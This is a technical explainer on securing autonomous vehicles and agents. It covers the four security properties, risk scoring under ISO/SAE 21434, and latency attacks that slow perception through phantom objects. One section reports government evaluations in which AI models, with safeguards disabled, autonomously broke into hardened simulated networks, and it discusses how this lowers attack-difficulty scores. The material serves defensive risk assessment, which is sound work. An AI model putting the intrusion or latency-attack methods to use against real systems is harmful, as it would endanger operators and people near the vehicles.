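# Security of autonomous systems: availability, confidentiality, integrity and accountability from deployment to decommissioning

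## What the four properties mean for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts towards a goal with little or no human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents, which are programs that read messages, files or web pages and then carry out tasks on a computer. TAS-S, a British research group on the security of autonomous systems, applies the term to systems with varying degrees of human absence, up to completely unsupervised operation, so a vehicle that asks remote staff for help a few times a day still qualifies.

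Security has to preserve four properties in an autonomous system. Availability means that the system and its data are usable when needed. Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised learns the information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data, software, models or commands. For sensor data, it also means that the data match the world. Accountability means that others can trace an action to the person, organisation or component that caused it, using evidence they can check.

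All worked examples use an invented fleet of 500 driverless delivery vehicles. Each vehicle produces 1 GB of raw sensor data a second and runs 10 perception cycles a second, so each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds and takes in 100 MB. The vehicles drive 10 hours a day at up to 15 metres a second (54 km/h) and have a service life of 15 years. Five remote staff are on duty, one for every 100 vehicles.

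### One cycle of sensing, estimating, planning and acting

Many autonomous systems follow a pattern that Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Autonomy?* describes as sense, think, act. Control engineers usually split the thinking into estimation (where is the vehicle, and what is around it?) and planning (what should it do next?). Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, a review of vehicles, robots and factories that hand part of their computing to remote servers, write the cycle as a set of equations. In simplified form:

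- The world moves on: xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)
- Sensors measure it: yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)
- The estimator reconstructs the state: x̂ₖ = E(y₀, …, yₖ)
- The controller issues a command: uₖ = C(x̂ₖ, rₖ, θₖ)

Here k is the cycle number, x is the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, y is the set of measurements, and w and v are disturbances such as wind and sensor noise. The controller must rely on the estimate x̂ because nothing on board provides x directly. The goal is r, and θ stands for stored parameters, including the weights of any neural network.

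In a delivery vehicle, the cycle begins when cameras, radar, laser rangefinders, wheel sensors and a satellite receiver send their 100 MB of data. The estimator reduces these data to a position, a speed and a list of nearby objects. The planner compares that list with the map and the delivery route, then picks a path. The controller turns the path into steering, braking and motor commands. The vehicle moves, and the next measurements reflect the movement.

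Data also enter as map changes, delivery orders, software updates and answers from remote staff. The vehicle stores its map, its models, its cryptographic keys, a short buffer of recent sensor data and a record of events. Data leave as position reports, fault codes, video for the remote staff and selected clips for training new models, and a workshop can read out more through a cable. One of the four properties can fail at any point where data enter, are stored or leave.

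How much of the loop should depend on outside links is partly determined by how fast each task needs a response. Ali and colleagues assign stabilisation, and estimation for fast-moving systems, to a controller on or near the machine. They leave fleet coordination, the training of perception models and audit logs to more distant computers, because these tasks can tolerate delay.

A software agent runs through the same cycle with different inputs and outputs. Its measurements are the texts and files it reads, and its commands are calls to other programs, such as one that sends a payment. It seldom has to respond within 100 milliseconds, but anyone who can write to a page it reads can change its input.

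### Definitions in the standards, and why the triad grew

The ITU recommendation *Security Architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT Applications* (1991), known as X.800, defines all four properties and is technically aligned with the international standard ISO 7498-2. Availability means being "accessible and useable upon demand by an authorized entity". Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, entities or processes. Data integrity means that data have "not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner", and accountability ensures that an entity's actions "may be traced uniquely to the entity".

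The better-known list has only three properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, often shortened to the CIA triad. ISO/IEC 27000, the overview standard for managing information security, is based on it. The 2014 edition, which the IADC Lexicon's *Information Security* reproduces, mentions accountability only in a note, as one of several further properties that "can also be involved". The final draft of the 2026 edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, defines twelve terms, and accountability is not among them. The published 2026 edition is no longer a terminology document, according to its foreword, so the omission is less significant than it may seem.

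The two standards define integrity differently, which matters for machines with sensors. ISO/IEC defines it as "accuracy and completeness", ITU as the absence of unauthorised change. Suppose a roadside transmitter imitates a navigation satellite and the vehicle's receiver passes on the wrong position. Nobody has altered the data after the receiver produced them, so they meet ITU's definition even though they are false. An autonomous system needs integrity in both senses.

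Accountability joined the list because the triad describes the condition of information but not who did what. The US National Research Council's computer security study, *Computers at Risk* (1991), gave the practical reasons. People make mistakes, systems contain errors, attackers get in, and specifications fail to capture what the owners wanted. When something goes wrong, the owners need to know what happened and who caused it before they can assess the damage, recover or go to court. Technical barriers also can't stop people from misusing access that their jobs require. An earlier draft of the chapter, *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, listed accountability as a fourth heading beside secrecy, integrity and availability, but the published study placed it among the principles of management control.

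The case is stronger for a driverless vehicle. After a collision, there may be no witness to what the vehicle was responding to, and the cause may lie with the manufacturer, the operator, a map supplier, remote staff or an attacker.

The four-property list is a convention, and other lists exist. In 1998 Donn Parker proposed six elements, adding possession or control, authenticity and utility to the triad. Some of his distinctions suit autonomous systems well. A thief who takes a vehicle with an encrypted disk possesses the data without breaching confidentiality, and an operator who has lost the decryption key still has the data but cannot use them. Parker's authenticity includes conformity to reality, which the false satellite signal violates. *From What to How* (Sayar, Messe and colleagues, 2025) describes another common set, which adds authentication, authorisation and accountability to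 the triad. The paper's own taxonomy has no top-level entry for accountability and places non-repudiation (a sender's or recipient's inability to deny a message later) under integrity. The advantage of the four-property list here is that each property corresponds to a distinct kind of failure in a control loop.

### The same properties in a control loop

Ali and colleagues model the main attacks as small changes in the equations. They represent tampering with a measurement or command by adding a quantity a to it, and a blocked message by setting a delivery indicator γ to zero.

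| Property | What fails in the loop | Example in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of measurements | The estimator receives y + a | A false satellite signal shifts a vehicle's reported position |
| Integrity of commands | The actuators receive u + a | A compromised component changes a steering command on the internal network |
| Availability | γ = 0, or the result comes after the deadline | A jammer blocks the radio link, or perception takes 300 ms |
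| Confidentiality | An outsider infers x, y, u or θ | A stranger learns delivery routes or copies a perception model |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why u took the value it did | After a collision, no record shows which model version was running |

A simple model shows why altered measurements and altered commands have different effects. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane and y the measured distance. In each cycle the controller issues the command u = −0.1y, which removes a tenth of the measured distance, and the next x equals x + u. An attacker now adds 0.5 m to every measurement, so the next x becomes x − 0.1(x + 0.5). A vehicle that starts in the centre is 0.44 m off after 20 cycles, or two seconds. It eventually settles at x = −0.5, half a metre to one side, where the altered measurement is zero.

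If the attacker instead leaves the sensor alone and adds 0.05 m to every command, the vehicle again settles half a metre from the centre. The sensor now reports this offset, so a simple check on the readings would find it. Falsified measurements are harder to detect because they affect both the vehicle's behaviour and the readings used to check it. Detecting them requires a second sensor or a residual test, which compares each reading with a model's prediction.

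ITU's definition of denial of service is useful for availability because it covers both the prevention of access and "the delaying of time-critical operations". A deadline is the latest time at which a computed result is still useful for controlling the system. A correct list of obstacles that arrives after the deadline is no more useful for braking than no list at all.

In an autonomous system, confidentiality covers what an observer can infer as well as what is disclosed. The ITU defines traffic analysis as drawing conclusions from the presence, absence, amount, direction and frequency of messages. For example, if the vehicles in a fleet send video only when they need help, someone who records their radio traffic can tell where they get into difficulty without decrypting the video.

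For accountability, Ali and colleagues ask for enough information to reconstruct which controller version, model update, remote request, human approval or security event contributed to a physical outcome. This requires more than a list of who logged in, because a software change made weeks earlier may have caused a swerve.

The properties also depend on one another. *Underlying Technical Models for Information Technology Security* (Stoneburner, 2001), a guide that the US standards institute NIST withdrew in 2018, describes how an attacker who learns an administrator's password can bypass the mechanisms that protect integrity, availability and accountability. It also describes how a system's confidentiality mechanisms become unreliable once an attacker has altered the system itself. Its observation that lost confidentiality cannot be restored still holds. Nobody can make a published video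 private again, whereas a vehicle can resume work when jamming stops and a workshop can reinstall altered software.

### Basic cryptographic tools

Much of the protection for messages, software and records relies on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, which is 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. Changing one bit of the data gives an entirely different value, and finding two inputs with the same value should be infeasible. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two copies of a file match. A hash alone doesn't identify who made the file, because anyone can compute one.

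A key is a sequence of symbols that controls a cryptographic operation. In symmetric cryptography, the communicating parties share one secret key. In asymmetric cryptography, each party has a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. Knowing the public key does not reveal the private one.

A message authentication code is a short tag computed from a message and a shared secret key. The recipient recomputes the tag, and a match shows that the message is unaltered and came from a holder of the key. The computation is fast enough for frequent messages inside a vehicle. The tag cannot settle a dispute between two holders of the same key over who sent a message, since either could have made it.

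A digital signature removes that ambiguity. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. ITU's definition of a digital signature includes protection against forgery by the recipient, and this protection makes signatures better for accountability than message authentication codes. Signatures take more computation, and they suit software updates and stored records.

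A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, organisation or device. A vehicle that trusts the issuer can check a signature from a server it has never contacted. Each certificate has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it early if somebody steals the matching private key.

### Why an authentic command can be unsafe

These tools verify where a message came from and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that it is safe to obey. Ali and colleagues name three ways an authenticated command can still be dangerous: it may be stale, rest on corrupted estimates, or come from an authorised service that an attacker controls.

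A remote staff member might see a clear junction in a video image and approve a turn. The approval carries a valid signature but reaches the vehicle two seconds after the camera took the image. In that time, a cyclist travelling at 5 metres a second has moved 10 metres, and the vehicle, if it was at full speed, has moved 30 metres. An attacker can create the same problem deliberately by recording the approval and sending it again at another junction, where the signature is still valid.

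Sequence numbers and time stamps inside the signed message protect against replayed and delayed messages if the vehicle rejects any that it has already received or that have expired. They do not help when the data behind the command are false. In the lane example, even if the controller had signed every steering command and the actuators had verified every signature, the vehicle would still have ended up half a metre off centre. Integrity checks must therefore also cover the measurements, and the vehicle needs its own limits on which commands it will carry out, whoever signs them.

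### What data volume and deadlines change

At 1 GB a second for 10 hours a day, each vehicle produces 36 TB of raw sensor data daily, and the fleet produces 18 PB. Sending all of it in real time would take 8 gigabits a second from every moving vehicle and 4 terabits a second in total. Storing it on board would fill a 4 TB drive in about 67 minutes. The vehicles therefore have to discard most of their data after using it once. A summary of 1 kB per cycle comes to 360 MB per vehicle per day, a hundred-thousandth of the raw volume.

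Discarding most of the data changes all four properties. The vehicle has to judge the integrity of a measurement within the cycle that uses it, because it cannot check the measurement again later. Discarding data leaves no recording to steal or examine, which helps confidentiality but weakens accountability. Keeping hashes of the discarded data does not restore accountability, because a hash can only verify a recording that somebody still has. Operators therefore have to decide in advance which small fraction of the data to keep, and this is the main problem in designing records.

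Human checking does not scale either. The fleet's five staff can respond to requests from vehicles, but they cannot inspect the output of 180 million perception cycles a day.

Real-time operation also makes ordinary availability figures misleading. The National Research Council describes a typical policy for a bank or airline terminal, which allows an average of less than 10 minutes of downtime a month, or 99.98 percent availability. A terminal counts as working if it answers within one second. A vehicle that runs 360,000 perception cycles in a 10-hour day and meets its deadline in 99.98 percent of them would miss 72. Those misses may do no harm if they are scattered through the day, but 72 in a row would leave the vehicle without fresh perception for 7.2 seconds, in which it would travel 108 metres at 15 metres per second. A requirement for a control loop therefore has to limit consecutive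 misses as well as the average.

### Security and safety

Safety concerns harm from any cause, including worn brakes, software errors and ice, while security concerns an adversary who acts on purpose and adapts to the defences. The two overlap when an attack can cause physical harm, but some security failures, such as a leaked video, injure nobody.

If each of the 72 daily misses happened independently of the others, three in a row would occur somewhere in the fleet about once in two years, and a safety engineer might accept that. But an attacker who can overload the perception computer or block a sensor can cause three in a row, or thirty, at a junction the attacker chooses. The National Research Council concluded in 1991 that planning for malicious acts needs a model of a real adversary, not a probabilistic model of nature. Threat analysis supplies that model by listing what an attacker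 might want and could feasibly do.

An autonomous system must stay safe even when it is under attack. In Lancaster University's *Lancaster’s Security Institute to lead £3M research node to examine cybersecurity*, Neeraj Suri, who leads TAS-S, gave the example of a driverless car that runs a red light after an attacker jams its satellite positioning. The car must still protect its occupants and do as little damage as possible around it. Security measures can also make a system less safe. A vehicle that rejects every message with an invalid authentication tag keeps out forged commands, but after a fault in key management it will also reject a genuine order to stop.

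### The stages of the lifecycle

A system's life has six stages: design and development, testing and approval, deployment, operation, maintenance, and decommissioning. Deployment includes loading the first keys and certificates. Maintenance covers repairs, replacement parts and over-the-air updates, which deliver new software or models over a network. Decommissioning covers resale, scrapping and the removal of keys and data.

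Much security work concentrates on the early stages, with good reason. Sayar and colleagues argue that engineers who verify security properties early find weaknesses sooner and spend less on incidents later. Their taxonomy divides supply chain integrity into manufacture, distribution, deployment and operation, with no stage after operation.

The later stages matter because each vehicle stays in service for 15 years. A vehicle that enters service in 2026 must still be able to check the signature on an update in 2041, by which time its supplier may have closed and its cryptography may be obsolete. If the operator replaces the fleet at an even rate, about 33 vehicles leave service every year, each carrying keys, maps and recordings.

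## Deciding what to protect and against whom

An operator cannot give every part of a system the same protection, so it needs a way to rank threats. Vehicle engineers derive security requirements from a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a structured list of assets, possible attacks, and the consequences and feasibility of those attacks. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, sets out the steps. UN Regulation No. 155 makes a risk assessment of the whole vehicle a condition for its approval (Breier and Hou, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 2026).

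### From assets to attack paths

The analyst first lists the assets, meaning anything whose loss or alteration would harm somebody. In a delivery vehicle, these include the perception software, the map, the cryptographic keys, the steering commands, stored video and the event records. Some assets are outside the vehicle. *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Bannour, Cassou-Mounat et al.), from a French research project, lists the remote control centre and the developers' premises among the parts that need protection.

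The analyst then pairs each asset with the security properties it needs. Steering commands need integrity and availability but little confidentiality, while stored video mainly needs confidentiality. A damage scenario describes the harm that follows when a property is lost, such as a vehicle entering a junction on a red light. A threat scenario describes the cause, such as altered planning software.

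Impact has four levels (negligible, moderate, major and severe) and four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy). It depends only on the consequence, so a sophisticated attack on a worthless asset has a low impact. Analysts can borrow criteria from other standards. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) takes its safety criteria from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and its privacy criteria from ISO/IEC 29100.

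An attack path is the sequence of steps from the attacker's starting point to the damage. Analysts often draw the paths as a tree with the attacker's goal at the root. The attacker must complete every step at an AND branch but only one at an OR branch (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023, *Risk Assessment Graphs*). To install altered software on all 500 vehicles, for example, an outsider must both enter the operator's network and take over the system that signs updates, but could enter the network either with a stolen password or through a software flaw. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest one.

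### Scoring feasibility and risk

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for rating attack feasibility, but it gives three examples. The most detailed, the attack-potential approach, adds up points for five factors. More points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
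| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Access ("window of opportunity") | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.

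The access score depends on who the attacker is. Breier and Hou give 0 points to an owner and to an analyst who buys a unit of the same type from a parts dealer and studies it in a laboratory. A workshop employee gets 4, and a stranger with minutes or hours at somebody else's vehicle gets 10. For a remote attacker, the score depends on which networks reach the target. An operator should take the laboratory analyst seriously, because a secret that all 500 vehicles share can leak from one second-hand unit.

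Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. These are the standard's example values, which Unger and colleagues reproduce:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Four threats to the example fleet

The table below applies the method to one threat for each property. The points follow the order time, expertise, knowledge, access, equipment.

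| Threat | Impact | Points | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability: a roadside jammer cuts the radio link to the remote staff | Moderate (operational) | 0+0+0+1+4 = 5 | High | 3 |
| Integrity: an outsider breaks into the operator's network and sends altered software to every vehicle | Severe (safety) | 17+6+3+1+0 = 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Confidentiality: a thief takes a computer from a parked vehicle and reads its stored video through an open debug port | Major (privacy) | 0+3+0+10+0 = 13 | High | 4 |
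| Accountability: an administrator alters the event records after a collision | Major (financial) | 0+3+7+1+0 = 11 | High | 4 |

The jammer has a moderate impact because it affects only the few vehicles within range. The score for the network intrusion assumes up to six months of work by an expert with some restricted knowledge of the operator's systems. A debug port is a connector that engineers use to read and control a chip during development. Breier and Hou's total for a stranger who reads out an open debug port is also 13 points.

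Lost evidence fits the four impact categories poorly. Altering a record injures nobody at the time, so the rating here reflects the loss to a victim who cannot prove a claim. Analysts who use only these categories could overlook the threat. The STRIDE checklist helps because one of its six headings is repudiation, which means denying that one took an action.

The operator then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept each risk. It cannot stop people from buying jammers, so it requires vehicles that can stop safely without the link, and it accepts the resulting delays. It locks the debug port, so the thief would have to disturb the chip's power supply to get past the lock. Breier and Hou score this attack at 18 points for a stranger repeating a known method. The lock therefore lowers the feasibility to medium and the risk from 4 to 3. Storing less video would also lower the impact.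 The operator sends a copy of its records to another organisation as soon as an event occurs, so that its own administrators cannot access that copy. It can share the cost of claims through insurance.

The network intrusion, with a risk of 2, would be the last to receive money and attention. Its low rank depends mainly on the 17 points for time.

### What AI attackers do to the scores

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results that make those 17 points hard to defend. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, AISI's hardest so far, in every completed run. They had no human help, and AISI had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

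AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network used to test the models. The models started with a network connection but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research domain. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest of its 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

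On the scale above, 15.4 hours scores 0 points. If the analyst allows a week for the fleet operator's network (1 point) and lowers expertise from expert to proficient, because the model supplies much of the skill, the total drops from 27 to 8. Feasibility rises from very low to high, and the risk from 2 to 5. The shorter time alone would raise both this much, since the total would be 11 if the attack still needed an expert.

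The evidence that AI lowers the expertise attackers need is more mixed. The US research organisation RAND concludes that AI agents make offensive operations possible for novices (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), lists a February 2026 attack in which somebody with little skill used several commercial AI services, but the attacker relied on stolen credentials and on devices with weak passwords. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

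AISI's test was also easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Against active defenders, a model might need longer or lose its access before it finished. Extra time would change little, because the total would still be only 11 if the attack took up to a month. Losing access would matter far more, but the scale has no separate factor for detection.

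For the example fleet, the result applies most directly to the offices, the control centre and the update servers. These are ordinary computers on a company network, and an intruder could use them to affect 500 vehicles without going near one. The same holds for a server that assigns tasks to warehouse robots, and for software agents, which run entirely on such computers.

The result does not show that a model can take over a moving vehicle, because the simulated network had no sensors, motors or in-vehicle links. Tests by the security firm Irregular on real software and hardware come closer. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on none of those rated elite. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial control system simulation in three of ten tries, according to *Claude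 Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

A model also cannot supply physical access. For the thief facing a locked debug port, access and equipment account for 14 of the 18 points. Even if a model reduced the points for time and expertise to zero, feasibility would remain medium.

### Subjective ratings that age

Critics object that feasibility ratings depend on the analyst's assumptions and go out of date quickly. Breier and Hou show how much the assumptions matter with an attack in which an electromagnetic pulse makes a vehicle computer accept unverified software. The attack scores 27 points for the first person to develop it, which means very low feasibility. It scores 11 (high) for somebody who repeats the published method on their own unit, 15 (medium) for a workshop employee and 21 (low) for a stranger. If the impact is major, the risk for the same computer ranges from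 1 to 4.

The standard's two simpler methods avoid this spread, but only by rating every attack that needs physical access as very low, even when a debug port is open. Breier and Hou also cite industry engineers who found that analysts differ widely in how they interpret the access factor.

They propose to narrow the analyst's discretion. The analyst should assume that the attacker is repeating a known method and has the widest access of anyone who could cause the damage. The analyst should not count a chip as resistant to attack until an evaluation supports that claim. These are sensible defaults for a vehicle with a 15-year life, because somebody may well publish an attack method while the vehicle is still in use.

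Ratings of remote attacks now go out of date within months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year, and newer models have since beaten that trend. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, models that anyone can download trailed the leading models by six to ten months. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, though it warned that downloadable models might not match the leading models' most recent jumps.

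Ratings become outdated, and the usual remedy is to reassess them periodically. NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its response to the December results, that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Breier and Hou would reopen a rating when the design or the expected attackers change, when the system gains a new key or security check, or when somebody publishes an attack on a similar component. The example operator does the same, and also reviews remote attack paths every six months and all other paths once a year. Each rating includes its date, the assumed attacker and the supporting evidence, which the auditors will need later.

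Automation can reduce the work these reviews take. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) presents DefenseWeaver, a program that scores attack methods on the same five factors. But reassessment by people or software only corrects outdated ratings. Two teams with different assumptions will still disagree until one has test results.

### When protecting one property weakens another

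A security measure can itself cause damage. The operator can judge this with the same method, by writing a damage scenario for the measure and comparing that damage with the damage the measure prevents.

The most difficult choice is whether to stop when sensor data look false. A vehicle that continues may hit somebody, but one that stops may block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision. If every suspicious reading causes a stop, anyone who can disturb a sensor can halt the fleet, and false alarms will cause further stops. When one sensor contradicts the others, a vehicle in the example fleet therefore ignores that sensor and first slows from 15 to 5 metres per second, which cuts its braking distance from 22.5 to 2.5 metres at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. If the remaining sensors cannot confirm a clear path, the vehicle enters its minimal risk condition, a stable state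 (usually a stop) for when it cannot continue its task. It stops outside the junction if it can.

Detailed records conflict with privacy. Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues point out in *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that engineers need crash reports and logs to analyse errors, but vehicles also hold sensitive data such as driving records. The example fleet keeps the 1 kB summary of every cycle, without images. It saves raw data only from 30 seconds before to 10 seconds after a collision, an emergency stop or a security alarm. Each recording takes up 40 GB, and the vehicle encrypts it. If a fault triggers none of these events at the time, investigators will have only the summaries.

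Encryption takes computing time that the control loop may need. A processor core that encrypts 1 GB a second would spend the whole 100-millisecond cycle on the 100 MB of sensor data. According to Hamad and colleagues, a widely used software scheme for authenticating messages on the internal network also adds processing load, and it requires intermediate controllers to store keys. Network chips with built-in encryption avoid much of this burden. The example fleet puts a message authentication code on every steering and braking command but does not encrypt these commands, because an outsider gains little from reading them. It encrypts raw sensor data on internal links only where the network chips can do so without delaying the cycle. It encrypts all stored video and all data that leaves the vehicle.

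Remote access speeds up repairs but gives attackers another way in. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. They recommend permanently disabling debug ports not needed in the field and requiring authentication for the rest. The example operator follows this advice and gives every vehicle its own key, so that a key taken from one does not give access to the other 499. Its technicians can remotely read fault codes and send signed updates, but they cannot remotely log in to a vehicle or control its motors. Any other repair requires a cable connection in the workshop, and the operator accepts that it will sometimes have to tow a vehicle there.

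## Keeping perception on time under attack

Perception lists nearby objects as they were at the moment of measurement, but the vehicle keeps moving while the computer works. At 15 metres a second, it covers 1.5 metres in one 100-millisecond cycle and 45 metres in 3 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead and the result takes 100 milliseconds, the vehicle stops within 24 metres, including 22.5 metres of braking. If the result takes 3 seconds, the vehicle has already passed the place where the pedestrian stood. The detection counts as unavailable because it came too late to use, even though it was correct.

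Ali and colleagues write the requirement as a condition on each cycle:

Pr(τ ≤ T) ≥ 1 − ε

Here τ is the delay from computation and communication, T is the deadline, Pr is probability and ε is the share of results that the designer allows to be late. For the example fleet, T is 100 milliseconds, and the earlier target of 99.98 percent means ε is 0.0002.

The probability of a late result depends on which scenes the vehicle meets. An engineer who measures τ on ordinary streets learns how often results are late there, but an attacker who can influence the scene may keep τ above T for as long as the attack lasts. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (September 2026), warns that a maximum derived from ordinary inputs is not a safe bound in that case. It recommends also measuring how late the results are, how many deadlines in a row the system misses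 and how long it takes to recover.

### Why running time depends on the scene

A detector's neural network usually performs the same number of operations on every image, but the number performed in later steps varies. The network proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS sorts the boxes by confidence, keeps the highest-ranked one, deletes those that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the rest.

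If 1,000 detection boxes cluster evenly around 10 objects, removing duplicates takes about 5,500 comparisons. If none of the boxes overlap, no comparison removes anything, and the total is 499,500. A latency attack, which makes a computation slow instead of wrong, can exploit this by creating many small, scattered phantom objects.

Next, a tracker links the detections to objects from earlier frames so that the vehicle can estimate their speed. With M tracked objects and N new detections, it compares up to M × N pairs. It also keeps an object for some frames after its last detection, because a pedestrian may reappear from behind a bus. Phantoms that appear and disappear therefore accumulate. With 100 detections a frame and objects kept for 30 frames, the tracker could hold close to 3,000 objects.

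Laser rangefinders (lidar) produce a cloud of points, which the computer first sorts into cells. Sorting time grows only in proportion to the number of points, so an attacker would have to add a conspicuous number of them to slow it much. Lidar detectors are more vulnerable at the non-maximum suppression (NMS) step, which many of them share with camera detectors.

### The attacks and how researchers tested them

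The early attacks targeted single detectors. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, 2023) describes an image pattern that overloads non-maximum suppression (NMS) with phantom objects while the detector still finds the real ones. A monitor that checks only for missing objects might therefore not detect the attack.

Also in 2023, Liu, Wu and colleagues attacked six lidar detectors in *SlowLiDAR*. They assumed an attacker who knows the detector completely and can alter the laser data on its way to the computer, either by moving points or adding up to 3 percent more. They tested the attacks on recorded street data, using one desktop processor and two graphics cards. Total processing time rose by about 2 to 327 times its normal value, depending on the detector and the hardware. For one detector, the increase was 85 times on a fast graphics card but only 5 times on the processor, where the neural network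 itself took most of the time. Alterations designed for one detector had much less effect on another.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added the tracker as a target. Its attacker knows the camera detector completely but not the tracker's settings. Across four perception pipelines and three graphics cards, the attack increased total latency by an average of 28.4 times its normal value. Under attack, one common pipeline took 1.08 seconds per frame on an RTX 2080 Ti.

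They then inserted modelled delays into the Apollo driving software and ran it in a simulator, with another car changing lanes or crossing at a stop sign. The vehicle crashed in 95 percent of 80 runs, compared with about 30 percent when only the detector was attacked and none without an attack. The paper's introduction gives 70 percent, but its table of runs supports the higher figure. The simulation tested how such delays would affect that software, but not whether an attacker could cause them on a road.

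*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on cooperative perception, in which vehicles exchange processed sensor data to see around obstacles. The paper assumes that the attacker controls one participating vehicle and knows the victim's model. The attacker alters the data it shares so that the victim's detector proposes far more objects. On a test vehicle's computer with an RTX 2080 Super card, the worst-affected of four algorithms slowed from 0.05 to 4.08 seconds a frame, an average increase of 91 times. Every frame took longer than 1.5 seconds, the threshold for a successful attack. The least affected algorithm averaged 1.01 seconds and crossed the threshold in 15 percent of frames.

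An existing defence against false shared data restored detection accuracy but made the delay worse, because it ran the perception pipeline repeatedly on data from different groups of vehicles. With the defence, one algorithm's latency increased by 778 times rather than 81 times.

The physical evidence comes mainly from projector attacks. *SlowPerception* (2024) projected patterns into driving scenes and filmed them from a moving vehicle. Perception then took 2.5 seconds on average, with 1,918 objects in the tracker. Gu and colleagues list another projector attack, DetStorm, with delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

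| Attack | Digital test | Simulated driving | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowLiDAR, Liu and colleagues | Altered recordings, timed on real hardware | None | None |
| SlowTrack, Ma and colleagues | Altered video, timed on real hardware | Modelled delays inserted into Apollo | None |
| *SlowPerception* | Altered images | Apparent collision rate of 97 percent, according to Gu and colleagues | Projected patterns filmed by a camera |
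| CP-Freezer, Wang and colleagues | Simulated sensor data replayed on a vehicle's computer | None | None on a road |

None of the perception attacks in the 2026 survey involved a full test on the road.

### When a slowdown becomes a missed deadline

A large slowdown in one step may hardly affect the total. Gu and colleagues give a simple model for steps that run one after another. Let b be the normal total time, f the share of it that one step takes, and A the factor by which an attack slows that step. The new total is b × (1 + f(A − 1)), and the system misses its deadline T only if

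A > 1 + (T/b − 1)/f

Suppose perception in the example vehicle normally takes 60 milliseconds, of which tracking takes 3, so b is 60 and f is 0.05. The vehicle then misses its 100-millisecond deadline only if tracking takes more than 14 times as long as normal.

In a test reported by the survey, SlowTrack increased tracking time 43-fold, from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The same factor would bring the example vehicle's total to 186 milliseconds, which is far below 3 seconds but would still make every result late.

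The delay can also build up. If a new frame arrives every 100 milliseconds and the computer processes all of them in order, it falls further and further behind. After 10 seconds, its latest result describes the street as it was about 4.6 seconds earlier. The example vehicle therefore discards waiting frames as soon as a newer one arrives, which loses some detail about how objects move but stops the delay from growing.

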